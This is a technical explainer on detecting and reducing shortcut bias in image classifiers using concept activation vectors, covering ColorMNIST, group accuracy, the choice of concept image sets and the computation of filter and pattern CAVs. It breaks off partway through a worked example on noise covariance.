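# Testing and reducing bias in image classifiers with concept activation vectors and concept distillation

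## How image classifiers learn shortcuts, and what a concept direction is

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9, species of bird, or benign and malignant moles. Engineers train it on labelled pictures and judge it by how often it labels new pictures correctly. That score doesn't show how the network chooses a label, and sometimes the network relies on colour, background or the age of a face. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) measures whether a trained classifier responds to such a property. People define the property, called a concept, by collecting images that show it, and the method turns those images into a direction inside the network. Engineers can then use that direction to train the network further so that it becomes less sensitive to the concept.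 In one form of this correction, concept distillation, a larger network supplies the direction.

### Layers, activations, logits and gradients

A neural network computes in stages called layers. The first layer takes the pixel values, each later layer takes the previous layer's output, and the last gives one score per label. An image's activation at a chosen layer is the list of numbers that layer produces for it. A layer with 512 channels, each a 7 by 7 grid of values, produces 25,088 numbers, so each image's activation there can be treated as a point in a space of 25,088 dimensions.

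A logit is the score a network gives one label before converting its scores into probabilities. A digit classifier has ten logits and predicts the digit with the largest one.

A gradient measures how fast one number changes as others change slightly. For example, the gradient of the logit for "zero" with respect to a layer's activation is a list with one entry for each activation value, giving the rate at which the logit rises or falls as that value increases. Training also uses gradients. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels, and each training step uses the loss's gradient to adjust the network's internal settings, called weights, in the direction that lowers the loss.

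Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training, usually briefly, on a network that already works. For example, in *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) cut each network in two at a chosen layer, froze the weights up to that point and fine-tuned the rest for ten passes through the data. Freezing matters because a direction found in a layer's activation space is meaningful only while the layers that produce those activations stay unchanged.

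### ColorMNIST

MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. In 2018 and 2019, several research groups coloured it to study what a network learns when an easy cue coincides with the intended one. In the version that later work on concept vectors uses, each digit from 0 to 9 has its own colour in the training set, so all zeros might be red, and the test set keeps the shapes but reverses the colours. *Concept Distillation* (Gupta, Saini and Narayanan, 2023) defines the reversal as one minus the colour. With red, green and blue each on a scale from 0 to 1, a red training zero is (1, 0, 0) and a test zero is (0, 1, 1), which is cyan.

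An ordinary network gets almost every test digit wrong. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, trained one thirty times and measured an average test accuracy of 0.2%. Gupta and colleagues measured 0.1%. Random guessing would give 10%. To score so far below chance, a network must follow a rule that is consistently wrong, as classifying by colour is once the colours are reversed. When Gupta and colleagues gave the test digits random colours instead, the same kind of network reached 16.63%, a little above chance.

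*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), calls such a setting underspecified. Several features, here colour and shape, would each give perfect accuracy on the training set, and the labels do not determine which one the network should use. Even without a bug in the training, networks then tend to use the simplest of these features. The textbook cites an earlier study in which networks learned colour over scale, scale over shape, and shape over orientation, regardless of architecture or training algorithm. The proposed explanation is that a network needs fewer parameters to memorise labels by colour than by shape. This tendency usually helps, because simple rules work well on new data of the same kind, but it does harm when the simple feature no longer predicts the label.

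A feature that goes with the label during development but not in use is a spurious correlation, and a network that relies on it has learned a shortcut. Some papers call this a "Clever Hans effect", after a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was found in 1907 to be reading the questioner's body language. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) recount the story in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* and add that whether a feature counts as a shortcut or a fair clue often depends on what people expect of the model and on expert knowledge of the field. For example, the ColorMNIST network would be excellent if somebody wanted a colour classifier. No method can work out from the coloured training digits alone that the task was to recognise shape, so that information has to come from outside. The example images that define a concept are one way to provide it.

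The inventors of the running example call it a toy, since converting the images to grey would solve the problem at once. They added the artificial colour so that reliance on colour could be measured exactly. Several datasets share the example's name, and scores on one version can't be compared with scores on another. *Learning Not to Learn* (2018) drew each training image's colour from a distribution around the colour assigned to its digit and gave the test digits random colours, while *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses a version with five classes.

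Real shortcuts are similar but less tidy. Rieger and colleagues note that in a widely used collection of skin images, about half of the benign cases show a coloured patch and none of the malignant ones do, so an ordinary network learns to treat the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. Dreyer and colleagues show a hair-colour classifier that treats a collar as evidence against blond hair, because its training photographs contain so many dark-haired men in suits. Keyboards mostly appear next to monitors, and a classifier's score for "keyboard" drops when the monitor is erased from the photograph but stays high when the keyboard is erased. The problem persists in newer architectures. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) finds shortcut patterns in both convolutional networks and vision transformers, across five datasets of faces, birds, chest X-rays,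 tissue slides and skin lesions.

### Why test accuracy hides the fault

Engineers normally split one collection of images at random into a training set and a test set, so both sets contain the same shortcut. Li and Vasconcelos (2019), in *REPAIR*, demonstrated the effect with digits they had coloured themselves. They measured colour bias as the fraction of uncertainty about the digit that knowing its colour removes, from 0 if colour is uninformative to 1 if it determines the digit. As they increased this bias, accuracy on the original grey digits fell almost to the 10% expected from guessing, while accuracy on held-out coloured digits stayed high. Collecting more images by the same procedure does not remove the shortcut, because the fault lies in how the images are chosen.

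To see the fault, one has to count each group separately. A group is the set of images that share both a class label and a value of the unwanted feature. Suppose a classifier has to tell women from men, and most of the women in the collection are young and most of the men are old, as in BFFHQ, a real dataset that Gupta and colleagues use. The counts below are invented.

| Group | Test images | Correct | Accuracy |
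|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 500 | 495 | 99% |
| Old women | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Young men | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Old men | 500 | 490 | 98% |
| All images | 1,020 | 990 | 97% |

The old women and the young men are the bias-conflicting samples, the images that break the usual link between the label and the unwanted feature. They make up 20 of the 1,020 images, so misclassifying most of them lowers ordinary accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. Average group accuracy is the mean of the four group accuracies, here 61.75%. Worst group accuracy is the lowest of the four, here 20%. Proportions this lopsided are normal in experiments. The face models in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), for example, were trained on 4,975 images from each of the two large groups and 25 from each of the small ones.

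Overall accuracy can be very misleading. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a network to detect breast cancer metastases in tissue slides from two hospitals, one of which produces pinker images. They chose the training and validation images so that 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other. The remaining 2% of each tissue type formed two small groups. Accuracy was 99.0% on the 200 validation images, which they used to choose the best version of the network, but worst group accuracy was 0.0%. Each small group had only two validation images, so the network's two errors must both have been in the same small group. On a balanced test set of 6,800 images, accuracy was 55.3% and worst group accuracy was 9.2%. Training accuracy did not reveal the problem.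 It was 100% in every group because the network had memorised the eight training images in each small group.

To measure group accuracy, someone has to know what the unwanted feature is, label it, and find or make images that break its usual pairing with the class. ColorMNIST is the extreme case. Its ten digits and ten colours make a hundred groups, but the training set fills only ten of them, so a random split would put no bias-conflicting samples in the test set. The test set uses reversed colours to include some.

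### From heatmaps to directions

Group accuracy shows that a network fails on certain images, but not whether colour is the reason, which engineers need to know to repair the network. The usual tool for finding the reason is a heatmap, which marks how much each pixel contributed to one prediction. Heatmaps work well when the shortcut occupies its own part of the image. Delzer and Bender added a watermark to the corner of face photographs and made it bolder on most of the smiling faces. The heatmaps of a classifier trained on these photographs highlight that corner.

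Heatmaps are poorly suited to detecting shortcuts such as colour, which aren't confined to one part of an image. In a red zero, colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a network that relies on colour and one that relies on shape can both produce a heatmap that highlights the ring. The problem is worse when a colour cast covers a whole tissue slide, and Delzer and Bender identify such overlapping, spread-out features as the ones that are hard to assess by eye. Age doesn't correspond to a patch of pixels either. A heatmap also covers only one image, while finding out whether colour matters for the class zero involves thousands of images. Some of these may lack the shortcut, so their heatmaps may look sound. The user also has no way to ask the method about colour specifically.

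A direction in activation space avoids both difficulties. To find the direction for "red", we feed the network plain red patches and patches in other colours, and record the activations at one layer. If the layer carries information about colour, the activations for the red patches will lie to one side of the rest. The arrow pointing from the rest towards the red ones then represents "more red", and is called a concept activation vector, or CAV. It can be computed with a simple linear classifier or by comparing averages. To test whether the network uses redness to recognise zeros, we take the layer's activation for an image of a zero, move it slightly along the arrow, and let the remaining layers recompute the logit for "zero". If the logit goes up, more redness makes the network favour "zero" for that image. Repeating this for every image of a zero shows how redness affects the class as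 a whole. The method doesn't require anyone to specify where in the image the redness is.

Concept activation vectors (CAVs) rely on the assumption that a layer represents a concept such as redness along a roughly straight line. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), who introduced the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, base it on earlier findings that simple linear classifiers can find meaningful directions in a network's activations. However, the method always produces a direction, even from two random sets of images with no concept behind them. The direction may also represent something that merely accompanies the concept in the example images. Finally, the method covers only concepts that somebody thought to name. Anders and colleagues raise this last objection, so before using CAVs they search for unknown shortcuts by automatically sorting large numbers of heatmaps.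 The objection has little force when the suspected shortcut already has a name, such as colour, age or a hospital's staining.

TCAV, which circulated from late 2017 and was published in 2018, measured a network's sensitivity to a concept but did not change the network. Anders and colleagues used the CAV to correct networks with Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), a family of methods first posted in 2019 and published in 2022. These methods even out the unwanted concept across all activations. Two papers in 2023 moved the correction into the training loss. In August, Dreyer and colleagues added a gradient penalty to ClArC, so that fine-tuning penalises changes in the network's output along the CAV. In November, Gupta and colleagues published concept distillation, which penalises alignment between a gradient and the CAV and takes the CAV from a larger teacher network. In 2026, Delzer and Bender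 compared two of the ClArC methods with rival approaches on small, heavily skewed datasets.

In practice the work goes in this order:

1. Name the suspected concept, and collect a concept set of images that show it and a negative set of images that do not.
2. Choose a layer, run both sets through the network and compute the CAV from their activations.
3. Test the classes of interest: find the share of a class's images for which a small step along the CAV raises the class score, and check that CAVs from random images do not give the same result.
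4. If the network responds to a concept that it should ignore, correct it, either by projecting the concept out of the activations or by fine-tuning with a penalty on sensitivity to the CAV. A larger teacher network can supply the CAV where the biased network's own activations mix up the concept and the class.
5. Measure average and worst group accuracy on images that played no part in the correction, with enough bias-conflicting samples among them for the figures to mean something.

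## Collecting concept images: how many, at what cost, and whose bias they carry

A concept activation vector picks up every difference between its two sets of images, including differences that nobody intended. A simplified model shows how. Suppose that each visible feature, such as old age or glasses, shifts an image's activation by a fixed arrow *dᵢ*, and that the CAV is the mean activation of the concept set minus the mean activation of the negative set. If a share *pᵢ* of the concept set and a share *qᵢ* of the negative set show feature *i*, then

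CAV = Σᵢ (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*) *dᵢ*

Suppose everyone in the concept set is old and nobody in the negative set is, while 60% of the first group and 20% of the second wear glasses. The CAV is then the vector for old age plus 0.4 times the vector for glasses, and a network that ignores age but responds to glasses will appear to respond to age. Real activations don't add up this neatly, and a linear classifier weights the features differently, but the two sets should still differ only in the concept.

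### Choosing the negative set

Kim and colleagues let users pick the concept images themselves or take them from a dataset already labelled for the concept, and the images needn't belong to the network's training data. Their basic method uses random photographs as the negative set. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) also uses random images, because these are often easier to get than images of a contrasting concept.

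Some random photographs will show the concept by accident, but this does little harm. If 30% of them do, the formula gives a CAV that is 30% shorter but points in the same direction. It is more serious if the concept images differ from the random photographs in other ways. Close-ups of striped cloth have no horizon, people or background, while random photographs often have all of these, so a CAV for "striped" may also point towards "close-up of a flat surface".

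Using contrasting concepts as the negative set removes much of this mismatch. To get a CAV for stripes, Kim and colleagues suggest using dotted and meshed textures as the negatives. All three are textures, so whatever textures have in common cancels out. *ConEx* (2026) also takes its negative images from the other concepts under study, as does *E-TCAV* (2026) in one of its experiments. The drawback is that the CAV represents stripes only as opposed to dots and meshes, and a different negative set would give a different vector.

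When the aim is to remove a shortcut, the most important feature to match between the concept and negative sets is the class itself, so Delzer and Bender advise taking both sets from one class. Their tissue slides from two hospitals show why. Suppose the concept set contained all the training slides from the hospital that supplied nearly all the healthy tissue, and the negative set contained all those from the other hospital. With equal amounts of healthy and cancerous tissue, healthy tissue would make up 98% of the concept set and 2% of the negative set. The CAV would then contain 0.96 times the vector for "healthy" as well as the vector for the hospital's staining, and a correction based on it would discourage the network from recognising cancer. Using only healthy tissue in both sets removes the "healthy" vector from the CAV.

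But a biased collection has few or no same-class images without the shortcut. In those slides, one of the two sets would have only eight training images. In ColorMNIST it would have none, because every training zero is red. Gupta and colleagues add that same-class sets tie the vector to one class. Comparing red zeros with zeros in other colours gives a CAV for zeros, so the other nine digits need their own sets.

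Their solution is to make the images. For ColorMNIST, the concept set consists of flat coloured patches with no digits, and the negative set consists of randomly shaped white blobs on black. These sets take almost no effort to make, but they differ in shape as well as colour. When the concept was a single colour, the researchers matched the sets better, using red patches as the concept set and patches in other colours as the negative set. Similarly, to get a CAV for the captions printed on some photographs, Kim and colleagues kept the caption and randomly shuffled all the other pixels. Age can't be shown in a coloured patch, so for faces somebody has to find photographs.

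The evidence is mixed on how much the negative set matters in practice. Gupta and colleagues tried four definitions of it on the BFFHQ faces. They fine-tuned a gender classifier and tested it on the bias-conflicting samples, old women and young men.

| Concept sets | Negative sets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Old women; young men | Women of all ages; men of all ages | 63% |
| Old people | Young people | 62.8% |
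| Old people; young people | Men and women of all ages | 62.8% |
| Old people; young people | Random internet images | 63% |

The uncorrected network scored 56.87%. The difference of 0.2 points between definitions is smaller than the spread of 0.79 over five training runs of the first one, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer any of the four. The researchers conclude that their method is stable with respect to the definition of the concept set. That holds for this dataset and for accuracy after fine-tuning, but the whole improvement is only about six points, so the four vectors could differ considerably and still lead to similar accuracy. All four definitions also rely on somebody having sorted the faces by age correctly.

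In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect melanoma and collected 70 images for each of several features that dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular vascular structures. When they used random images as the negative set, the linear classifiers behind the CAVs reached only 50 to 65% accuracy on new images, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy rose to 60 to 75% when they instead used images that experts had marked "absent" for the feature.

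The second set of vectors had a different fault, visible in their cosine similarities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The CAV for regular vascular structures had zero or negative similarity with every other concept's CAV except the one for irregular vascular structures, where it was 0.11. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negative set caused this positive similarity. Both vectors point from lesions without vascular structures to lesions with them, so both partly mean "vascular structures present". Comparing regular with irregular structures directly would remove that shared part. In its skin-lesion experiment, *E-TCAV* still pools images marked "absent" into one negative set for all concepts, so it is open to the same objection.

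Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, similarly conclude from theory that the vector can depend strongly on the non-concept images, which are chosen rather arbitrarily and which earlier work had largely overlooked.

### How many images

Researchers have mostly used between 30 and 200 images per concept, a range better explained by how many images they could get than by any calculation. Many of them draw on Broden, which combines four labelled datasets and covers more than 1,190 objects, parts, colours, scenes and textures. Wenkmann and Garreau put its average at about 50 examples per concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) wanted at least 150 images of each object, 50 for training and 100 for testing. Only 148 objects had that many images and were large enough in the picture. In medicine, *In-hoc Concept Representations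 to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025) builds its concept images from retinal photographs in which annotators had marked each sign of disease pixel by pixel.

| Source | Concept | Images in the concept set |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Arms and rival concepts for the class "dumbbell" | 30 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Old women; young men | 48 each |
| Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues | Objects from Broden | 50 |
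| Nicolson and colleagues | Features of skin lesions | 70 |
| *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* | Signs of disease in the retina | 128 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Colour in ColorMNIST | 150 |
| *E-TCAV* | Concepts in SCDB, a collection with a mask for each concept | 200 |

Kim and colleagues used 30 images from a popular search engine to show that a widely used classifier relied more on arms than on the other concepts tested when it recognised dumbbells. This fits an earlier finding that an image generated to represent what the network had learned about dumbbells included an arm holding one. Thirty images were enough for a distinctive object in a network trained on everyday photographs, but 70 were too few to give good vectors for subtle features of moles.

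Gupta and colleagues tested how the number of concept images affected the correction. On ColorMNIST, accuracy peaked at 150 images per set, so they adopted that number. There is no obvious reason why more coloured patches would reduce accuracy, so the peak probably reflects that dataset and its tuning rather than a general optimum.

The variety of concept images matters as well as their number. In the retina experiments, each concept image drew on one or more source photographs. When each pair of concept and negative images drew on a single photograph, the two sets were barely separable in the network's activations, even though there were many pairs. The experiments stopped at ten source photographs per image because there was not enough data to use more.

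The negative set is easier to enlarge because random images take almost no effort to collect. Wenkmann and Garreau show that using more of them makes the CAV vary less from one random draw to the next. But more images can't correct a mismatch between the concept set and the negative set. With a thousand random photographs instead of fifty, the vector for "striped" would still represent the same mixture of stripes and close-ups, and would do so more consistently.

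### What the labels cost

The main argument for concept images is that they take relatively little work to collect. Other ways of specifying what a network should ignore also need human labels, and the methods differ mainly in how many images a person must look at and what that person does with each.

| What people supply | Work per image | Images involved |
|---|---|---|
| Concept and negative sets | Decide whether it shows one property | Tens to a few hundred, from any source |
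| Pixel masks | Mark the region that should not matter | Typically the whole training set |
| Group labels | Record the class and the unwanted feature | A representative part of the training set, or all of it |
| Bias-conflicting samples | Recognise a rare combination | Few in the end, after a search through many |

Pixel masks take the most work to make. One established method that Gupta and colleagues describe requires a mask with an entry for every pixel of every training image. For ColorMNIST, a rule can replace the masks, since the digit's shape should determine the answer and no single pixel should affect it, but nobody has an equivalent rule for age. The same masks can also be a good source of concept images, as the retina experiments and *ConEx* show.

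Group labels take less work per image, but more images need them. Delzer and Bender consider assigning these labels by hand often infeasible. One method they tested requires group labels for all training and validation images. ClArC needs them only for a representative subset, and software can sometimes propose the labels.

Searching is the main work in collecting bias-conflicting samples. If 2% of the women in a collection are old, someone must look at about 2,400 photographs of women to find 48 old ones. Gupta and colleagues say that concept images are usually easier to obtain, but they give no times or prices. Their main BFFHQ result also used bias-conflicting samples as its concept sets, so it doesn't show that concept images are easier to obtain. The variants that compare old people with young people, or with random internet images, come closer to showing this.

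An experiment in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a rough idea of the time involved. Its 125 participants, recruited through an online work platform, were paid based on a $12 hourly wage, for a total of about $800. Each looked at ten photographs and guessed which of four labels a classifier had chosen. Before guessing, participants in three groups ticked which concepts were present from a list of 8, 16 or 32. A fourth group saw example images instead of concepts.

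| Concepts listed | Median time per photograph | Share of the concepts present that people found |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% |
| 16 | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% |
| 32 | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% |

With eight concepts, a yes-or-no judgement took a little over two seconds. At that rate, one person could check 300 images for a single concept in about eleven minutes. Labelling 20,000 images would take about twelve hours and cost roughly $145. These figures are optimistic, because judging a new photograph for only one concept takes longer per judgement, and people working at this speed missed more than a quarter of the concepts present. Even so, labelling a medium-sized collection is probably affordable when anybody can see the feature. A small concept set has the greatest advantage when only a specialist can do the labelling, when the collection runs to millions of images, or when it contains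 no bias-conflicting samples. Whichever method engineers choose, the test images still need group labels.

The same experiment is the source of the advice to show readers no more than 32 concepts in an explanation. This limit doesn't apply to the number of images that define each concept. When participants could choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Extra concepts didn't help them predict the classifier's label either. They guessed correctly 64.8% of the time with 8 concepts and 63.6% with 32, compared with 60.0% for the group that saw example images. Participants never had to tick more than 32 concepts, so the limit is based on their preferences and the steady fall in what they noticed, not on a sharp drop above 32. The limit doesn't affect an engineer testing one suspected shortcut, but running every Broden concept through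 a classifier would far exceed it.

### Stereotypes, label errors and contested categories

People choose concept images by typing a word into a search engine or taking a labelled folder from a dataset, so they inherit somebody else's idea of what the word looks like. Kim and colleagues made a CAV for "CEO" from images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three pictures closest to the vector all showed pinstripes, which the researchers connect with the suits and ties a CEO may wear. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a CAV for "model women", the top three all showed women wearing neckties. Both vectors summarise their images correctly, but an engineer who used the "CEO" vector to test whether a network responds to seniority would partly be measuring its response to clothing. Images from a search engine can have the same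 problem, because the first results for a job title may well show people of the same sex and age in the same clothes.

Labelled attributes have a different weakness, which is that they can carry the annotators' bias into the CAV. CelebA, the collection of celebrity faces from which Delzer and Bender took their smiling photographs, also marks each face yes or no for attributes such as "young" and "attractive". Neither has a sharp boundary, so careful annotators can disagree. If 10% of the images in each set belong in the other and the mistakes are random, the difference between the two means shrinks by 20% but keeps its direction. If annotators instead judge age by hair colour, they put grey-haired people of fifty in the "old" set and dark-haired people of sixty in the "young" set. The CAV then tilts towards grey hair, and collecting more labels from the same annotators won't correct this.

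For race and gender, there may be no correct label. Kim and colleagues tested two widely used classifiers with race and gender concepts. They found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" and confirmed an earlier observation that a classifier associated ping-pong balls with a particular race. Their racial concepts divided people into Latino, East Asian, African and Caucasian. They remark that curated images for fairness analysis are readily available. This is true, but it is part of the difficulty, because the curators chose the categories. A photograph doesn't settle a person's race or gender, so the label records how somebody read the face, perhaps with help from clothing, make-up or setting. A high score therefore supports the claim that a network treats faces with this label differently. That can be enough to expose unfair treatment, but the claim should specify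 the image collection and its labels rather than refer to a group of people in general.

Some shared features are harder to notice because they have no social meaning. Nicolson and colleagues made a CAV for the dark borders around some photographs of moles, but it responded mainly to the top edge of the image. When they randomly flipped the concept images horizontally and vertically, the classifiers behind the CAVs for dark borders, dark corners and rulers all became more accurate. This suggests that the original sets had a positional bias, although the dark-border CAV's response became only slightly more even.

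### Collections that disagree, and concepts that are hard to learn

Replacing the whole image collection changes the CAVs more than any single flaw in it does. Ramaswamy and colleagues took one network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, and computed CAVs for the same 32 concepts from two labelled parts of Broden: ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. Both sets of vectors worked well, ranking an image with the concept above one without it about 92% of the time in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal. Yet the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was only about 0.08. For "ceiling" it was 0.267, and for "rock" it was slightly negative.

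Some of that gap may come from computing the vectors, since two samples from a single collection also give somewhat different results. But the results of the two other explanation methods that Ramaswamy and colleagues tried also changed with the collection. One method attached concept names to 123 individual units of the network, and 60 of them received very different names from the two collections. One unit was "pool table" according to ADE20k and "horse" according to Pascal. The other method explained the scene "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, and by plaything and road with Pascal. The researchers suspect that the mix of images is responsible, since dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal but only 0.5% of ADE20k. They recommend a collection that resembles the network's training data, but admit that few labelled collections exist. Flat colour patches are convenient,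 but they are a poor match for the training data.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also object that concepts are often harder to detect than the classes they are supposed to explain. People who explain "bathroom" by "toilet" assume that the network detects the toilet first. The researchers tested this assumption by training linear classifiers to recognise concepts from a standard network's activations. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is high when images with the concept rank above those without it, and adjusted the scores to make rare and common items comparable. The median score was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they are supposed to explain. For a collection of bird photographs, the medians were 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and its five most important concepts all scored lower, from toilet at 39.9% down to screen door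 at 9.6%. If a concept is harder to detect than the class, the network probably isn't using it to recognise the class, and a strong association between the two may be only a correlation.

This objection is weaker for shortcuts, which are usually easier to learn. In the melanoma study, the CAV classifiers recognised dark corners, dark borders and rulers with 80 to 90% accuracy, well above their accuracy on the medical features.

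### Checks that expose a bad set

The easiest check is to look through both sets before any computation, list the features that images might share, such as sex, clothing, background, position and image quality, and count how often each one occurs in each set. Any large difference will enter the vector, as the formula at the start of this section shows. Swapping a few images often removes the difference.

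Most people check a CAV by measuring how accurately its linear classifier separates new images. Accuracy near 50% means that the concept set has failed or that the layer doesn't represent the concept along a line. High accuracy is much weaker evidence that the set has worked. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a classifier to detect a concept such as "horse", collected 50 images without a horse that it wrongly accepted, and trained a second classifier with those images as its concept set. Over 148 concepts, these second classifiers averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the real concept, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The two kinds of vector had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". Some of that overlap may be legitimate, since a cow shares legs and fur with a horse. But Gupta and colleagues accept any CAV whose classifier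 exceeds 70% accuracy, so an average CAV trained on false positives would pass. Accuracy on the training images is uninformative because the activations have so many dimensions that the classifiers separated all 148 sets perfectly.

Sorting images gives a better idea of what the vector means. Kim and colleagues rank images that were not used to make the CAV by their similarity to it, then look at both ends of the ranking. This revealed the pinstripes. It helps to sort images from a class unrelated to the concept, because features the vector picked up by accident stand out there. Looking at the middle of the ranking as well guards against judging the vector only by its best examples.

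Nicolson and colleagues add two checks. The first is to compute CAVs for related concepts and see whether their similarities make sense: regular and irregular versions of a feature shouldn't be most similar to each other, and "old" shouldn't be close to "glasses". The second applies to convolutional networks, whose activations keep the layout of the image, so their CAVs can be reshaped into a grid that shows which positions have the most weight. The weight should be concentrated in the corners for a CAV of dark corners, but not in any particular corner for a CAV of rulers.

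The most demanding check is to build a second pair of image sets from another source and repeat the test. The two vectors needn't match closely, but a conclusion that holds for only one of them reflects the images rather than the network. Sometimes it is best to drop the concept. Nicolson and colleagues dropped their medical features because random negatives gave poor accuracy and "absent" negatives gave vectors that didn't represent the intended concepts. They kept the vectors for corners, borders and rulers.

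## Computing the concept activation vector

Once the two image sets are ready, computing the vector takes seconds or minutes. The engineer picks a layer, runs both sets through the network, fits a direction to the recorded activations, scales it to a standard length and checks how well it sorts images left out of the fit. Fitting is the step that most often goes wrong. The usual method finds the direction that best separates the two sets, which can differ a lot from the direction in which the activations change when the concept is added to an image.

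### Choosing a layer and recording activations

Networks tend to represent simple concepts, such as colours and edges, in early layers and more abstract ones, such as a sticking plaster next to a mole, closer to the output. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, therefore choose the layer according to the concept. Even textures can differ widely in how their representation changes with depth. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, trained ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on ImageNet. After every pass through the data, they computed CAVs for Broden's textures in each of the network's four blocks of layers. They then ranked the textures by how early in training and how accurately the CAVs recognised them. "Wave" ranked first in the first block, second in the second and 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout.

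Correcting a classifier with a CAV requires freezing every layer up to the one that supplies the CAV, so choosing an earlier layer leaves more of the network to fine-tune. But an early layer may not represent a concept like age along a straight line. Dreyer and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer for all their networks, reasoning that it most likely keeps different concepts apart.

The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 outputs 100,352 numbers per image, so 60 concept images and 60 negative images produce a table of 120 rows and 100,352 columns. Both sets need the same resizing and cropping, or the vector will encode differences in preprocessing.

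### Filter CAVs and pattern CAVs

Each image *i* has an activation *aᵢ* and a concept label *tᵢ*, which is 1 if the image shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't. Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier on these pairs. The classifier computes a score *w*·*aᵢ* + *b* for each image and predicts "concept" when the score is high enough. The filter CAV is the weight vector *w*, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two predictions and points to the concept side.

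Several kinds of classifier will do. Most researchers use a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest gap on either side, and others use logistic, ridge or lasso regression. Ridge regression is the easiest to write down. It chooses *w* and *b* to minimise

(1/*n*) Σᵢ (*tᵢ* − *w*·*aᵢ* − *b*)² + λ‖*w*‖²

The first term is the average squared error in predicting the label. The second penalises large weights, with a strength λ that the engineer sets. Without this penalty the problem would have no unique answer, because infinitely many weight vectors can fit 120 images perfectly when each image is represented by 100,352 numbers.

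The pattern CAV reverses the prediction. Instead of predicting the label from the activations, it predicts each activation value from the label, and the slopes of these 100,352 small regressions make up the vector. The method chooses *h* and a constant *c* to minimise

Σᵢ ‖*aᵢ* − *tᵢh* − *c*‖²

and the solution is

*h* = cov(*a*, *t*) / var(*t*)

Pahde and colleagues took this idea from brain imaging, where researchers had found that a classifier's weights reflect unrelated activity as well as the signal of interest.

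With two labels, the formula reduces to something simpler. Let *p* be the share of images that show the concept, μ₊ and μ₋ the mean activations of the two sets, and *ā* the mean over all images. The mean label is *p*, so the label lies 1 − *p* above its mean for concept images and *p* below it for the others. Therefore

cov(*a*, *t*) = *p*(1 − *p*)(μ₊ − *ā*) − (1 − *p*)*p*(μ₋ − *ā*) = *p*(1 − *p*)(μ₊ − μ₋)

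The variance of the label is also *p*(1 − *p*), so the two factors cancel and the pattern CAV is the difference of the means, *h* = μ₊ − μ₋. Labels of +1 and −1 would halve its length but leave its direction unchanged.

FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, subtracts the mean activation of all images from the mean activation of the concept images. Schnoor and colleagues show that the result equals the pattern CAV multiplied by the share of negative images, so the two point in the same direction. They also show that ridge regression approaches this direction as λ grows, at least when the concept and negative sets are equally large. A strong penalty makes the adjustment for correlations between activation values negligible, which leaves only the difference of means. Increasing λ therefore moves a ridge CAV from a filter CAV towards a pattern CAV.

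Dividing the vector by its length gives a unit vector. This changes how much a step along the CAV raises or lowers a class score, but not the direction of the change, so anyone who compares CAVs or penalises sensitivity to them should use a standard length.

Engineers can also normalise each activation value before the fit, which matters a great deal for filter CAVs. Pahde and colleagues prove that multiplying one activation value by a factor γ also multiplies the pattern CAV's entry for it by γ, matching the change in the concept's true effect, but divides the weight from unpenalised logistic regression by γ. Suppose a concept shifts two values equally and both methods correctly give (1, 1). If the first value were on a scale ten times as large, the true shift and the pattern CAV would both be (10, 1), but the filter CAV would be (0.1, 1), about 79 degrees away. In experiments, rescaling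 the values first brought filter CAVs closer to the true direction, though never as close as pattern CAVs.

The last step is to test the vector on new images. Schmalwasser and colleagues, for example, had 120 images of each texture and used 60 to fit the CAV and 60 to test it. A filter CAV has its own threshold. For a pattern CAV, the natural threshold is halfway between the two means, so an image counts as showing the concept if *h*·*a* is greater than *h*·(μ₊ + μ₋)/2.

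### Why the best separator can point the wrong way

Imagine a layer with only two activation values. Adding the concept to an image raises the first by 1 and leaves the second alone, so the true concept shift is (1, 0). Both values also vary between images for unrelated reasons, say lighting. This noise has the covariance matrix

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

which means that each value has a variance of 1 and that the two have a correlation of 0.8. When one is high, the other usually is too.

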